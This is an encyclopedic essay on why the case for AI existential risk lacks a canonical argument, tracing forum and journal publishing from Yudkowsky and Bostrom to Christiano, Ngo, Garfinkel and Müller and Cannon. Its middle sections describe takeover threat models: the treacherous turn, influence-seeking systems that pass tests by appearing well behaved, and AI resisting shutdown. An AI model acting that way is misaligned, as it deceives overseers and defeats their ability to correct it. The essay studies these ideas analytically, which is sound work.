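# Blog and forum publishing and the missing canonical argument for AI risk

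## What a canonical argument is, and where the case for AI risk is published

The case for AI risk is the reasoning behind the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Its proponents include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI. They and others have set out the reasoning many times, in blog posts, forum threads, think-tank reports, books and a few academic papers. None of these texts is recognised as the canonical argument, meaning the one a sceptic has to answer. Much of the writing has appeared on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and some people blame the lack of a canonical argument on this way of publishing.

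### The case in outline

The simplest version of the case starts with companies' attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive work. A single such system could draft a contract, design a drug trial and write the software to run it. Nobody has a dependable method for giving such a system the goals its designers want. A system that ended up with other goals would have reason to gain power and to stop people from switching it off. If it were capable enough, or if many such systems were working at once, people could permanently lose control.

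Alignment is the problem of getting the goals right. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the aim broadly, as AI that behaves "in line with human intentions and values". Many writers use the word more narrowly, to mean getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Alignment fails in a small way when developers want a chatbot that gives honest answers, but train it on users' ratings and get one that flatters, because flattery earns good ratings.

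The case for AI risk also relies heavily on two further claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system could surpass every human engineer and still aim only to increase the number of paperclips, and knowing that people find this goal absurd would give it no reason to change it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means. A system that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems would both have reason to acquire computers and money, and to avoid being shut down.

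These two claims are not enough to establish the conclusion. Orthogonality implies that a capable system could have bad goals, but leaves open whether ordinary training would produce such a system. Instrumental convergence concerns systems that pursue long-range goals, and a sceptic can reply that future systems may have no such goals, or may be too weak to act on them against resistance. A complete argument must also settle three questions, which proponents answer differently: how likely misaligned systems are, whether people would notice and correct them in time, and whether such a system could overcome human resistance.

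### Four tests

A canonical argument, the kind of text that the philosopher David Chalmers asked for in 2023, has to pass four tests.

The proponents of a position must accept its canonical argument as their case. They can dislike some of its sentences, but they must be willing to admit that if the argument fails, their position is seriously weakened. Otherwise a critic could put a lot of work into refuting it and then be told that nobody relied on it.

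A canonical argument must have explicit premises and an explicit conclusion. Suppose a text rests on four premises, and a reader thinks each one is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. A critic who agrees about the first three but puts the last at 10 percent arrives at about 5 percent. Both can see that they disagree about the last premise, whereas if the premises were implicit, they would know only that one of them is worried and the other is not. If the premises together entail the conclusion, these figures are lower bounds on its probability, since the catastrophe could also happen in a way the premises do not describe.

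A canonical argument must have a stable version, so that people who read it ten years apart find the same words and earlier replies still address the text they are reading.

Finally, critics must be able to cite the argument and answer it. The argument therefore needs a fixed place in the literature, and critics need a venue where their answers will reach the people who hold the view.

An argument doesn't have to be correct to be canonical. John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" paper argues that running a program does not amount to understanding, and philosophers who think Searle is wrong still start from that paper. A canonical argument for AI risk could be just as useful to the people who reject it.

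Several kinds of text do their jobs well without passing all four tests. A popular introduction has to persuade newcomers to take the subject seriously, so its author uses vivid cases and avoids premises that specialists would dispute. A text can also be widely read without being accepted. *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast published in April 2025, has had more than 9 million views, according to a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and built the forecast's website. Lightcone promoted the forecast, but the appeal's author considers its timelines too short and reports many other disagreements with it.

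An influential book can shape a whole field's thinking and stay famous after its readers have abandoned some of its main premises. Refuting the book then no longer refutes their views. In an official consensus report, panel members with opposing views have to agree on the wording, so the report is more likely to survey the evidence and expert disagreement than to argue step by step for a conclusion that half the panel would refuse to sign.

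### How a text appears on the forums, and how in a journal

LessWrong grew out of essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, began posting on a group blog in 2006. Anyone can open an account and submit a post. Moderators check newcomers' submissions and decide which posts go on the front page, where they want material of lasting interest that aims to explain rather than persuade. All other posts stay on the author's personal page, where anyone can still read them.

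Readers vote posts up or down, and votes from users with high standing count for more. The site ranks posts by a mix of score and age, so even popular posts become less visible as newer ones arrive. Readers discuss each post in public comments below it, and the author often takes part. About three times a week, the moderators mark a post as "curated" and send it to a mailing list of tens of thousands. Since 2019, Lightcone Infrastructure has also run an annual review of the best posts. Authors can group several posts into a sequence, a series meant to be read in order, and can edit both posts and sequences after publication.

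The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is harder to get into. Its 2021 user guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people who can post without review. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to qualify. Other writers can post a piece on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it to the Forum, or they can submit it for review. They get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the piece is rejected. During the review, the piece is public on LessWrong, and reactions there help the administrators decide. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

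The founders chose this design because they thought immediate publication, easy linking and quality ratings from many readers would serve a young field better than journals and conferences. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, researchers were welcome to post anything they would raise with a colleague in the lab. The founders also hoped the site would become the field's archive and library, but a library's readers may not have the background that a colleague in the lab already has.

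In a survey, 34 early users rated what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. New theoretical research scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2. Attempts to package, explain or summarise earlier work scored 3.7, and informal discussion of the most basic questions about advanced AI scored 3.3. The differences mean little with so few respondents, and 3.7 is still a favourable score. Still, a writer who wanted the most eager readers would have done better with a new idea than with a careful restatement of old ones. Newcomers who consulted the guide for a place to start found four sequences from four different lines of research.

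At a journal, most of the scrutiny comes before publication rather than after. The author submits a manuscript, an editor decides whether to send it for peer review, and two or three specialists, usually anonymous, write reports on it. The author revises, sometimes more than once, and the process can take a year. If the editor accepts the paper, the publisher issues a version of record with a permanent identifier, and later corrections appear as separate notices. Other scholars cite that version, and databases track the citations. A critic can submit a reply, which counts as a publication for the critic. Large computer science conferences work in much the same way, but faster.

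Publishing in a journal helps an argument meet some of the four tests. It provides a stable version and a recognised way to answer it. Referees may also press an author to spell out premises, though a forum author can do so unprompted. A forum post has a permanent address too, but the words at that address can change. No editor can confer acceptance, so a paper can pass peer review and remain one person's version of the case.

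### How much appears where

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest attempt to count posts and papers side by side, though it is now dated. It covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 pieces from blogs and 707 papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Forum posts in its dataset outnumbered papers by about three to one.

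*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* reports that the number of papers seemed to fall in the most recent years, just as forum posts were multiplying. The team suspected their method. They had started from a bibliography of early 2020 and added to it cautiously by hand, so newer papers were missing. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, and ran it over the server's whole artificial intelligence section. It found 4,621 more alignment papers. With these included, papers outnumbered forum posts by more than two to one, although the exact figure depends on a cut-off that the team chose after skimming the results.

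The same project can therefore support opposite conclusions about where the field publishes. The correction leaves a finding about subject matter largely intact. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the original collection into five clusters, and the one they labelled "alignment foundations", which covers basic concepts and formal theory, sat mostly on the Alignment Forum. Comparatively few people wrote this work, and it had little connection with the applied research. Foundational theory is more closely related to the case for AI risk than a paper on how to train a chatbot is, though it is not the same thing. Also in 2022, about half the respondents to a survey by Thibodeau and colleagues named the Alignment Forum as their main place for sharing research, according to the LessWrong post *Unintentional AI safety research*.

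Newer counts tend to cover papers and leave out most forum writing. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its compiler started with about 350 known papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and summarise the ones on safety. The compiler warns that searching through citations will miss many blog posts. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed research, deliberately leaves out both forums, though it grants that they are central to discussion in certain communities.

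Lightcone reports that new submissions to the forum LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, but much of that was machine-written text that broke the site's rules, so the figure is a poor guide to how much serious argument appeared. A better guide is the topic index on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, which lists 216 posts under "corrigibility" alone. Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. A critic who wants to answer proponents' views on it has to choose among those posts.

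There are many papers on alignment, and technical research in the field stopped depending on forums long ago. But most safety papers at the big machine-learning conferences report methods and experiments, and few argue that AI is dangerous enough to make the work urgent.

Publishing on forums may have caused the absence of a canonical argument, because scattered posts written for insiders gave critics nothing definite to answer and put no pressure on proponents to settle on one text. Another possible explanation is that the case would not fit into one argument in any venue, since it rests on many separate considerations and its proponents disagree about which of them matter. Defenders of the forums argue that open discussion examined the arguments better than journals would have, so the lack of a single text does not indicate a lack of scrutiny.

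## How the case came to be spread over one book and many posts, 2006 to 2020

Much of the early case for AI risk appeared on Overcoming Bias, the group blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson before LessWrong. Most of Yudkowsky's essays were about how people reason, and he made the argument about AI in instalments, between pieces on probability, evolution and ethics. LessWrong started in March 2009, according to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible. Yudkowsky's essays, arranged in sequences, later came out as a book.

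In 2008, as well as blogging, Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to an academic volume about global catastrophic risks. But Hanson, an early and persistent opponent, was on the blog, and the two argued there.

### The 2008 debate on sudden takeoff

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could increase its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected that an AI good enough at AI research would redesign itself, and that the improved version would be even better at redesigning itself. He thought one system could become capable enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations, which people make in many places and soon copy or sell, so no single project would get far ahead.

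The answer determines how many chances people get. If Yudkowsky was right, one system's goals would settle the future, and its makers would have one attempt at choosing them. If Hanson was right, people would deal with many systems of moderate ability and could learn from each failure before a larger failure occurred.

The debate ran through a long series of posts, with guest contributions from James Miller and Carl Shulman. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, collected the earlier material in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. The ebook has about 730 pages, including about 430 of blog posts and a summary by Kaj Sotala of more than fifty.

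The ebook gave critics a fixed text to cite. An economics blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, though the blogger was surprised that Hanson thought it plausible at all. But the ebook records a disagreement between two people, so nobody could treat it as the proponents' agreed statement of their case.

### Chalmers's premises

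In 2010 part of the argument reached an academic journal. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* as premises and a conclusion, thirteen years before asking for a canonical argument for AI risk. The paper uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly simplified wording, the argument is:

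1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, before too long, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research would be a defeater.

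Chalmers supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who are trying to produce it should succeed faster. The second premise relies on the observation that people can usually improve the method that produced a piece of software. The third needs the further assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. If each system can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on its own designer, enough repetitions lead to superintelligence.

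The paper also explains how this could fail. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements would never stop, but intelligence would level off at about 21 percent above the starting point, far short of superintelligence. Hanson or anyone else could see exactly which premise to attack, which is Chalmers's stated reason for writing speculative arguments in this form.

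However, the argument concludes only that superintelligence will exist, which is not in itself a catastrophe. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible results, alongside the end of the human race. The paper later discusses how to make a good outcome more likely, but the four-line argument has no premise about what goals a superintelligent system would have or whether people could control it, so a reader could accept every line and not be worried.

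Chalmers also noted that the earlier discussion had taken place mostly outside universities, on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Chalmers suggested that the speculative flavour of the idea had put academics off. Such sources could be awkward to cite. The paper quotes a 1996 web article by Yudkowsky for its argument and forecast, but a footnote adds that the article has since been marked "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the forecast.

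### The book, and the premise that held it together

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI could cause a catastrophe. He had introduced the terms "orthogonality thesis" and "instrumental convergence" in earlier work, and the book used both ideas in a single long argument. It is the closest the early literature came to a canonical text. It had a publisher and fixed wording, philosophers could review it, and many people who went to work on AI risk had read it.

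The clearest account of how its argument works came five years later, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019), by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Adamczewski identifies three features of the argument: the danger comes from a failure of alignment, there is a discontinuity (a sudden large jump in one AI system's abilities rather than gradual progress), and an existential catastrophe is the likely result. "Existential" covers both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

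Hanson had attacked the premise of the discontinuity in 2008, and Bostrom's argument depends on it in several places. For example, Bostrom claims that a single system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Under gradual progress, the most capable system would have rivals almost as good. If it tried to seize power, it would face those rivals and the governments and companies that use them. A system that had jumped far ahead would not face this opposition.

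Another is the "treacherous turn". A system with unwanted goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off, and to stop behaving well once they no longer can. If progress is gradual, systems should pass through a stage where they have this motive but are bad at acting on it. Some would fail to hide their aims, or would try to deceive people and get caught, which would give everyone a warning. A sudden jump could skip that stage, so that the first system to attempt deception would already be good at it.

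The discontinuity also rules out learning from mistakes. If AI stays at roughly one level of ability for long enough, people can use the systems, see small accidents and correct the faults before more powerful versions arrive, but a sudden jump leaves no time for this. So a reader who no longer assumes a discontinuity still has the alignment problem, but loses much of Bostrom's support for the claim that it will probably end in catastrophe.

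People who discussed Adamczewski's analysis online disputed how much is lost. One reader was confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough to be safe, but was less sure about anything faster. Accidents could get worse for decades while governments argued over the cause, and some countries could speed up AI research in the hope that smarter systems would help. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter summarising the field, added that an early fault may be obvious but still hard to fix, and that people may keep using a faulty system because it is "aligned enough" to be useful. These replies are reasonable, but they depend on claims about politics and commercial pressure that Bostrom's version, with its sudden jump, largely did not need.

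Many of the ideas in the analysis came from Adamczewski's colleague Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel's own criticism of the book's reasoning reached a wider audience through an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Adamczewski never finished the document, which dates from February 2019, but posted it on a personal blog that May, "despite significant flaws", because a new job left no time to revise it. A reader suspected that it had already been discussed privately in Google Docs and wondered whether public comments were still worth writing.

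### Arbital, the encyclopedia that ran out of writers

Between the book and these later critiques, Yudkowsky tried to replace scattered posts with a more orderly site, Arbital. Alexei Andreev, who built it with him, describes the project in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky proposed the idea in the summer of 2014, and the two began work in January 2015. Arbital was meant to be a better Wikipedia, in which each page explained one concept and the software chose a reading order based on what each reader already knew. Later stages would add debates, then ratings for pages and users. Yudkowsky's description of the plan was 55 pages long.

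The team mainly wanted to explain AI safety. But they reasoned that a site only about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would not be widely used or accepted. So in 2016 the team, now with two more members, switched to intuitive explanations of mathematics. At its peak the site had about a dozen regular writers and between 50 and 200 readers a day.

Andreev found that everyone wanted to read such explanations but almost nobody wanted to write them. One person the team had approached contrasted Arbital with question-and-answer sites, where a writer helps a particular person and gets thanked for it. On Arbital, the writer had to choose a topic, imagine an unknown reader, and rely on other people's pages for the background, which they might explain in a way the writer disliked.

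The team then turned to debate. They built pages for single claims, where readers could record how likely they thought each claim was, so that anyone could see where people disagreed. This format would have suited the case for AI risk well, since a critic could have attacked one premise at a time, but it did not catch on either. In a 2017 progress report, *What's up with Arbital?*, the team blamed the difficulty of the problem and disagreements among themselves. Andreev later gave a harsher explanation, writing that the community rarely summarises its debates for the public and that most of its members will not do the work that a detailed, explicit argument requires. Andreev cites Jessica Taylor as a counterexample, because she mediated a discussion between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and then wrote it up.

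Arbital's history is some evidence against blaming forums for the lack of a canonical argument. The site was designed to consolidate material, but it lacked people willing to do that work. However, the team spent most of its effort on software and mathematics and kept the site half closed for much of its life, so Arbital provides little evidence about what would have happened if somebody had paid a few good writers to produce one argument about AI.

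Yudkowsky kept writing about alignment there. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) puts the total at about a quarter of a million words, spread over many pages. The pages had no set reading order until 2025, when the LessWrong team moved them to its own site, chose about twenty of the best and tested an order on paid readers. The introduction to that selection, LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, says that neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed the choice or the order. The pages on orthogonality and corrigibility each explain a single idea carefully, but readers have to guess how Yudkowsky would join the ideas into one argument.

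### New arguments in separate posts

By 2019 many people who worried about AI no longer relied on the whole of Bostrom's argument. Adamczewski describes two departures from it. In one, Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, kept misalignment as the source of the danger but dropped the assumption of a discontinuity. In their view, misaligned systems could spread gradually through the economy, and human values would slowly lose influence on the future. Adamczewski thought they had left open whether this would count as an existential catastrophe.

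Other writers also dropped alignment from the argument. They argued that AI could help malicious people, make war between great powers more likely, or intensify competition until it eroded what people value. None of these dangers requires a sudden jump, but Adamczewski judged that the harms would rarely be existential in scale. Shah added that nobody had explained why these dangers were specific to AI rather than common to any powerful technology.

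The best-known replacement is Christiano's *What failure looks like*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 17 March 2019. Christiano writes that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and he describes two other routes.

In one scenario, society gets better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap between what is measured and what people want, because it tries many strategies and keeps whatever scores well. Police forces end up creating a false sense of security, and companies manipulate their customers. For a while people notice and fix the measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to understand. There may never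 be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

The other route ends abruptly. Training searches through a huge number of possible patterns of behaviour and keeps the ones that perform well. Some of these patterns may seek influence for its own sake, and they would also perform well, because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. Testing systems for good behaviour then rewards the ones that are best at appearing well behaved. These systems remain useful until some crisis, such as a war or a major cyberattack, in which so many automated systems fail together that people cannot recover.

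This second route keeps Bostrom's idea that an AI might hide its aims, but doesn't require a single system to leap ahead of the others. The systems behave well only as long as this serves their aims. Christiano notes that catching small failures promptly might mean that no medium-sized ones occur as a warning, which partly answers the objection that gradual progress would expose clumsy deceivers early. But he says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, and he describes what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment" without arguing that we will fail or estimating the probability of catastrophe.

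Christiano also wrote that "none of the concerns in this post are novel", and he did not present the post as a revision of Bostrom's case. Readers soon needed help with it, so a post in July 2020 condensed the long discussion underneath it, and another in September tried to clarify what it meant. The title of Christiano's post had also changed, and Shah's remarks on Adamczewski still use the earlier one, "More realistic tales of doom".

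Two months before Christiano's post, the researcher Richard Ngo had tried to count the arguments in circulation. Ngo went to a conference on beneficial AGI and was struck by how much the attendees' reasons differed. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) lists six, any one of which a person could believe without the others:

1. A superintelligent system that maximises a badly specified goal will seize control, and will improve too fast for anyone to correct it.
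2. Even designers who knew exactly what they wanted would not know how to make a system try to do it.
3. AI built with familiar methods will come to dominate the economy, and competition will punish anyone who slows down to align it.
4. No human's values are reliable enough to guide the distant future, even with an AI that follows them faithfully.
5. People could use obedient AI to build terrible weapons or a permanent dictatorship, or could cause a disaster by accident.
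6. AGI will affect the world so much that it is worth finding out how to steer it, even if nobody can yet say what will go wrong.

Ngo identified the first argument as the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He noted that Hanson and Christiano rejected its assumption of very fast progress, while Shah and the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would maximise anything. Shah was persuaded mostly by an argument like the sixth. According to *AN #80*, an issue of Shah's newsletter, people at MIRI thought they had very strong arguments, while Christiano thought the same arguments were plausible but not extremely strong evidence.

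Ngo thought that having so many arguments for one conclusion was weak evidence against their quality, because when a field keeps its conclusion and changes its reasons, its members may be looking for ways to defend what they already believe. But Ngo also gave an example, credited to Beth Barnes, that points the other way. Before anyone had built nuclear weapons, people could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, an uncontrolled chain reaction or political instability. A movement against the weapons might have been just as divided about its reasons and still have been right to worry.

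One reader who had been involved since the early days thought the charge unfair, and wrote that many of the other arguments were old but "perhaps later didn't get written up clearly". Ngo apologised and promised to reword the passage. In the original sentence, quoted in the reader's comment, the variety of arguments was "evidence against their quality" and the suspicion fell on "your reasons". The post now has the fairer wording "(weak) evidence" and "the reasons given", so the reader's objection is to words that are no longer there.

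### Why nobody put the pieces back together

According to Shah's summary of Adamczewski's analysis, there were several newer arguments for AI risk, but none was "made in great detail" and they were "spread out over a few blog posts". The most detailed version of the case was still a book from 2014. Many of the people it had helped to persuade now doubted one of its main premises, but nobody had published a revised version of the full case.

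The dates offer some support for the view that the forums caused the case to be scattered. Activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, according to the EA Forum, and the site relaunched in late 2017. The Alignment Forum followed in 2018, and the posts by Ngo and Christiano came within months. Because the forums welcomed short pieces, they may have attracted ideas that would otherwise have gone into longer works. A referee might also have asked Christiano to say how likely failure was, or how the new account related to Bostrom's.

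But the alternative to a post is often no publication at all. Adamczewski had to choose between releasing a flawed draft and not publishing it. A LessWrong moderator who picked out Ngo's post for wider circulation regretted that it had so few connections to earlier writing, but admitted that adding them might have doubled the work. Journals don't remove that work, and they don't oblige one author to update another author's book.

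The change in content has explanations that could apply even in a field that published only in journals. In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo suggested that newcomers had formed new views, that some early proponents had changed their minds, or that the emphasis had shifted while the beliefs stayed much the same. Another commenter thought the cause was progress in AI. As narrow systems succeeded at more and more tasks, it became easier to imagine people building a dangerous AI directly, without it having to improve itself first.

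People still tried to consolidate the arguments on the forums. Ngo later withdrew much of the post's classification in a note at the top. Arguments 1, 2 and 3 and a stronger version of 6 now seemed to Ngo to be parts of a single argument about humans becoming the second most intelligent species, and Ngo no longer considered argument 4 an AI safety problem. The note refers readers to a long report in which Ngo had developed the combined argument, published as a series of forum posts in September and October 2020.

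## The view that forum publishing left critics without a text to answer

In a 2024 journal article, the philosopher Leonard Dung complained that people who warn of extreme risks from AI usually give no systematic argument. A few had explained in detail why AI might threaten humanity as a whole, but mostly in blog posts, forums and think-tank reports. Dung called many of these pieces insightful and took ideas from them, but thought that publishing this way had made the case hard to judge and criticise.

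The case for AI risk is hard to judge because informal writers seldom state their premises explicitly enough for a sceptical reader to assess them. Nobody has produced a canonical, detailed version either, so critics have no clear target. Academics also have little reason to look for one, since a philosopher who spends three months on a careful reply to a forum post cannot list the reply as a publication when applying for a job. Dung's impression, which was not based on measurement, was that criticism of the case was mostly poor as a result.

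Dung was explaining why the criticism is weak. Explaining why there is still no canonical argument requires a further claim about the proponents. When a critic attacks a premise of a well-known paper, its defenders have to give up the premise, repair it or show that they can do without it, and any of these makes the next version clearer. When the case is spread over hundreds of posts, a proponent can answer the same objection, perhaps sincerely, by pointing to a different post, so nobody has to decide which premises matter. Critics then keep attacking versions that few people hold, and proponents see little need to agree on a text because they keep meeting criticism that doesn't address their views.

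Even well-informed critics have had trouble finding the argument, and proponents have disowned the versions that critics wrote down, as we would expect if this view is right.

### A critic who knew the literature

Proponents could not say that Ben Garfinkel, the source of many of Adamczewski's ideas, had read too little. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in July 2020, he said he mostly disagreed with the arguments that people had worked out in detail, especially those in *Superintelligence*. He had more sympathy for some newer arguments, but those existed only in a few recent blog posts. The interview was recorded about a year before it came out, so he was probably describing the literature of 2018 and 2019.

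One of his disagreements was about how an AI comes to have bad goals. Garfinkel wrote on the EA Forum that a system's goals and abilities tend to take shape together during training. If a company trains a house-cleaning robot only to minimise dust, the robot will start to behave badly long before it could take over the world, and probably before it can work a door knob, so its makers will see that they chose the wrong goal. A catastrophe would require a training method that looked promising but produced murderous systems, and people would have to miss the problem until those systems existed. Garfinkel doubted both, but still considered AI safety a high priority.

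When a reader asked him for the best introduction to the risks, he recommended Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He added that the cleanest statement of the classic argument might be some chapters of *The AI Does Not Hate You*, a popular book by the journalist Tom Chivers. This counts in favour of Dung's diagnosis, because a researcher in Bostrom's own institute was sending people to a journalist for the argument.

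Garfinkel had also suggested in his slides that if people had missed important problems with the classic arguments until recently, they should worry about their ability to judge new ones. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, objected that readers there had noticed many of the problems. As evidence, Dai linked to four of his own posts and comments, because those were the easiest to find. Garfinkel agreed that there had been good early critiques, including some by Hanson and Grace, but thought that many people had become more sceptical only in the previous two or three years. He partly credited a 2018 post by Christiano against a fast takeoff, and saw no clear reason why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s. The objections were as scattered as the arguments, so forum publishing may have made good criticism hard for proponents to find, as well as making the case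 for AI risk hard for critics to find.

But the format Garfinkel chose for his own criticism, a 158-minute podcast interview, was no better. Søren Elverlin, who answered it in two presentations to an online reading group, complained that podcasts are poorly suited to close analysis because speakers cannot place every qualification carefully, don't point to the passages they are criticising, and raise more arguments than anyone can answer in a reasonable space. Elverlin's answer was itself 80 minutes of video. In it, he concluded that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

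Howie Lempel, who had conducted the interview, replied that the show notes linked to written versions of some of the criticisms. Elverlin had seen them but set them aside early on, and now thought this might have been a mistake. Lempel doubted he would find time to watch the videos.

Elverlin could at least compare what Garfinkel said with the fixed wording of a book and an ebook, which nobody could have done for "the" argument as proponents held it in 2019. The fixed wording did not settle what the classic argument was, and neither side's choice of format had much to do with LessWrong. A fuller text did make a difference later. When Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report with numbered premises, Garfinkel reviewed it in writing, and Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* lists the review alongside the report.

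### The argument that Müller and Cannon built

Two philosophers in Eindhoven set out to test whether the standard argument for AI risk was logically sound. They had no agreed text to quote, so Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assembled one from what they called "rough indications in the literature". It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control.
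2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence like that of humans, but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning, as in "a bank lends money, the river has a bank, so the river lends money."

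They then tried to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as pointless, and a superintelligent system should be able to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. A chess program beats every human but has no information about the world beyond the board, so it is unclear how such a system would threaten anyone.

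Müller and Cannon also imagine an AI that plays Go. People who worry about AI suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that bribing its opponent would help. They apparently do not suppose it could also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why it should be capable of some of these thoughts and not others.

When the paper came out, Cannon posted a summary on LessWrong and asked readers what the paper had missed. One of the first replies objected to the words "would be beyond human control". The commenter said that few proponents believe this, that most hold that a superintelligent system *could* escape control, and that some add that the probability is unacceptably high. Müller and Cannon agreed that the point was important and that the argument might be structured differently without the stronger claim.

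Other readers thought the paper had misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which puts no limit on what a system can think. An AI could know that its goal was wrong and pursue it anyway. One reader who said this was a moral realist, who believes that there are facts about right and wrong. Another started from the opposite view, that human ethical reasoning only weighs some desires against others, and also rejected the paper's conclusion, finding nothing in the Go example to worry about.

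Several readers thought the reconstruction left out too much. One thought much of the reason for worry came from *Value is Fragile*, a blog essay by Yudkowsky arguing that a future that lacked even a small part of human values could be worth almost nothing. Another wanted to add the instrumental convergence thesis and the claim that a harmless-looking goal can still be dangerous. A year earlier, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) had called orthogonality and instrumental convergence the "two cornerstones" of the theory. Müller and Cannon had made only one of them a premise, though they replied that they mentioned the missing steps in passing.

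The bluntest reader told the critics that valid arguments with plausible premises did exist, and that they had not looked "hard enough or charitably enough". They answered that they had looked for the strongest argument in the literature and would like to see a sound one. The reader advised them to try proving that AI poses no such risk and see where the proof failed. That may be good advice, but the critics had some reason to complain, since they had asked for the argument and were given a way to look for it themselves.

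Proponents disowned the critics' version, as the view predicts, but forum publishing is only part of the reason. Müller and Cannon worked mainly from Bostrom, whose book sets out instrumental convergence at length, so they could have included that argument regardless of what LessWrong had published since.

The journal process did not fix the problem either. *Ratio* received the paper in January 2021 and accepted it in June, after a revision. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* thanks reviewers for two journals, as well as Stuart Armstrong and Olle Häggström, who had both written about AI risk. The premise that superintelligent AI "would" be out of control survived their comments, but a forum reader questioned it almost at once. That reader's correction is in a comment thread, however, and a philosopher who looks up the article in *Ratio* will find the original premise.

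Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He could not think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he proposed treating all intelligence as instrumental. He also argued that ethical thoughts are open to the AI after all. By then the dispute was fairly precise. It was about whether a system that can reflect on its goals would also change them, and why it should change them in a direction that suits people. Müller and Cannon's premises may have been wrong, but because they wrote them down, Häggström could say exactly where he disagreed.

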